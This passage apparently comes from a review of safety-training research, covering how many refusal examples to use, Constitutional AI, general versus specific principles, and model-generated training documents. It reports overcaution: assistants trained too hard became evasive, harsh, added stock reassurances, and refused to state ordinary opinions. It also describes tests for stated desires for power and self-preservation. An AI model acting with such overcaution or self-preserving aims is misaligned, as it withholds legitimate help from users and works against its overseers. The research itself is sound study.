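The best number of examples is about 410 if a harmful answer carries a penalty of 5 and about 810 if the penalty is 20. Beyond 1,000, nearly all the harm is gone and further examples mostly add refusals. A study that measured only harm would show it leveling off, and a developer might think the extra examples simply had no effect.

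The curves can change with the kind of examples used. Neither team varied the number of examples in which a harmless request that sounds dangerous gets a helpful answer. Adding such examples might lower R without raising H much, since they would show the model that a word like "kill" isn't enough reason to refuse. If so, a developer could safely train on more refusals than these experiments suggest.

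### The number of principles

People can also write instructions about how to behave and let a model produce the examples. Meta used a simple version of this for Llama 2. The team told the model to be safe and responsible, collected its answers to risky prompts, and trained it to give those answers without the instruction. This raised safety scores, and adding an answer template for the specific type of risk to the instruction raised them further. But when the model's original answer was already good, the instruction could make the new one vague, so Meta kept the new answer only if its safety reward model scored it higher.

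Anthropic developed a fuller version of the idea in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The researchers wrote 16 principles, mostly about avoiding harm, and used them in four steps:

1. A helpful assistant answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful response.
2. The assistant criticises its own answer according to a randomly chosen principle, then rewrites it.
3. The researchers tune a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
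4. A model compares pairs of the new assistant's answers, again using a random principle. The researchers train a reward model on these comparisons and use it for reinforcement learning.

The researchers also varied the number of principles in the second step, but this had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores a reward model gave the rewritten answers. They expected more principles to make the answers more varied, which would help in the later reinforcement learning, but did not measure this quantitatively.

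The result applies only to the rewritten answers, not to assistants trained on them. Many of the 16 principles were also similar and addressed harm in general, so using more of them may have added little new content. Using many principles did seem to help in the fourth step, where the reward model behaved noticeably more robustly than when every comparison used the same principle.

Repeated revision involved the same kind of trade-off as adding safety examples. Each revision made answers more harmless according to the reward models, but less helpful. Too much reinforcement learning made the assistant overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurances to most of its answers to provocative prompts.

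The 16 principles were only part of the human input. The team also used 42,496 provocative prompts written by people and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. The principles replaced human judgements about harm. Without them, people would have had to label another 182,831 pairs.

### General and specific principles

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how specific the principles need to be. They wrote four principles for each of five traits they wanted to discourage in an assistant, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. They then wrote nine general principles, all different ways of asking which answer was best for humanity. The paper sometimes describes these nine as a single principle.

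In their cleanest comparison, the researchers changed only the principles and kept the questions and answers the same. A model chose between the answers according to one of two sets of principles, and the researchers trained a separate reward model on each set of choices. They then tested how often each reward model preferred the harmless answer to new questions about nine related traits.

The specific principles worked slightly better overall, but the general ones did almost as well on some traits. The general principles did worst on an AI's insistence on its own identity. Their reward model scored the harmless answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that this trait has less to do with the good of humanity.

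The general principles worked only with the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. The next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse, even though the same 175-billion-parameter model had made the choices for both.

Kundu and colleagues also trained an assistant with a reward model that combined the general principles with human comparisons of helpfulness. Crowd workers found it about as helpful and nearly as harmless as an assistant trained with Anthropic's earlier principles. Without the helpfulness comparisons, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps. A short set of principles could replace much of the human input about harm, but the assistant still needed human input about helpfulness.

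Someone still has to decide what "best for humanity" means in each case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the model interprets such a phrase using its training data, so it may favour views that are common there, and developers may not notice before release. Kundu and colleagues raise a similar concern about leaving moral questions to a model whose reasoning people can't inspect. Detailed principles take more work to write but leave fewer of these choices to the model.

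A detailed list of principles doesn't guarantee detailed control over a model's behavior. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet studied how closely a trained model follows each principle in its constitution. Twenty principles could have the effect of only a few if the model ignores some or treats several as the same.

### Better judgement or a habit of refusing

A model that has learned why a request is harmful should recognise the same harm when the request is worded differently. Bianchi and colleagues tested this by training some models on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others on the same requests written as instructions. The models trained on questions were more likely than the others to obey harmful instructions, so they applied what they had learned about refusing less reliably when the wording changed.

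The same researchers compared a model's stated opinions with its behaviour. Even without safety training, a model usually gave a safe answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it often complied when told to write an argument for the claim. The base model apparently already had the information it needed to reject the claim, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. The safety examples had to teach it to use that information when following instructions.

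Some of what the models learned carried over to a different kind of harm. Bianchi and colleagues also tested models on 100 instructions to justify physically dangerous advice, such as putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe to reduce pollution. Models trained on more safety examples complied with fewer of these instructions, which contain few of the alarming words in typical harmful requests. But the researchers counted any answer that began with "No" or "I am sorry" as a refusal, which gives little evidence of why the model refused.

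Solaiman and Dennison tested the models on new questions, but these came from the same eight categories and had the same format as the targeted training examples. In a test less like the training data, the models completed short phrases about people of various genders, races and religions. The largest tuned model used fewer derogatory words than its base model, but it also made odd new associations, such as "heterosexual" for Muslims. Smaller tuned models still linked Muslims with terrorism. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, a tuned model gave the intended answer, that they never can, but its reasoning was inconsistent because it then excused some killing of civilians by soldiers.

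The best evidence of broader learning is that general principles taught Kundu and colleagues' reward model to recognise harms that its training questions did not target. Those questions were about traits such as a desire for power. The researchers then tested the model on 500 pairs of answers to more conventional harmful requests, where four crowd workers had agreed on which answer was less harmful. It did better than a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harm.

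It is less clear that the assistant trained with this reward model had learned to judge. In another test, the researchers gave it statements and asked whether it would say them. It answered "No" to nearly all of them, including a statement that the country should welcome immigrants, and explained that an AI should not express opinions on such matters. An assistant with this habit would also deny wanting power, even if it had learned nothing about power in particular. On separate multiple-choice tests, it showed less inclination towards power, survival and wealth than the earlier assistants, but was similar to them on most other traits. All of these tests measure what an assistant says, and Kundu and colleagues don't claim that its statements reflect desires.

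The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of assistants. The assistant trained without helpfulness comparisons looked the safest on a harm score that doesn't penalise evasion. But crowd workers instructed to mark down evasive answers rated it lower as training continued.

None of these experiments shows whether a small set of examples or principles holds up against people who try to get around it. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected expert attackers to get past their models' refusals.

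### From written rules to thousands of documents

More recent projects use models to expand written rules into much larger training sets. *Open Character Training* (2025) applies Anthropic's method to an assistant's persona. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a process in which models do nearly all the work contractors did for InstructGPT. One model writes documents that describe a constitution's rules in various settings, another writes questions to which the rules apply, and a third, given the constitution, answers them. A fourth model judges the trained assistant's answers during reinforcement learning.

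As with seed examples, models can generate more documents from the same rules, so the size of such a dataset is a poor measure of human input. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) used four models to expand two sets of rules into about 47,000 documents each, or 47.5 million tokens. The researchers specified 36 subject areas and 68 document types, and had the models cover their combinations.

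This project also has a better control than the book and Wikipedia passages that Solaiman and Dennison used. The same model wrote each planned document twice, once for each set of rules, so the two datasets match in subject, format and length. The researchers removed documents that copied long phrases from the rules, and they reserved some names for testing. Both steps make it harder for a model to do well by memorising text.

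*Constitutional adapters* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a smaller scale, with 1,960 constitutional records and 1,995 control records, each set containing about 5 million tokens. The researchers trained on both sets from the same starting points and repeated this three times. Because the datasets are so closely matched, a difference in behaviour is much more likely to come from the values in the text than from its format or length.
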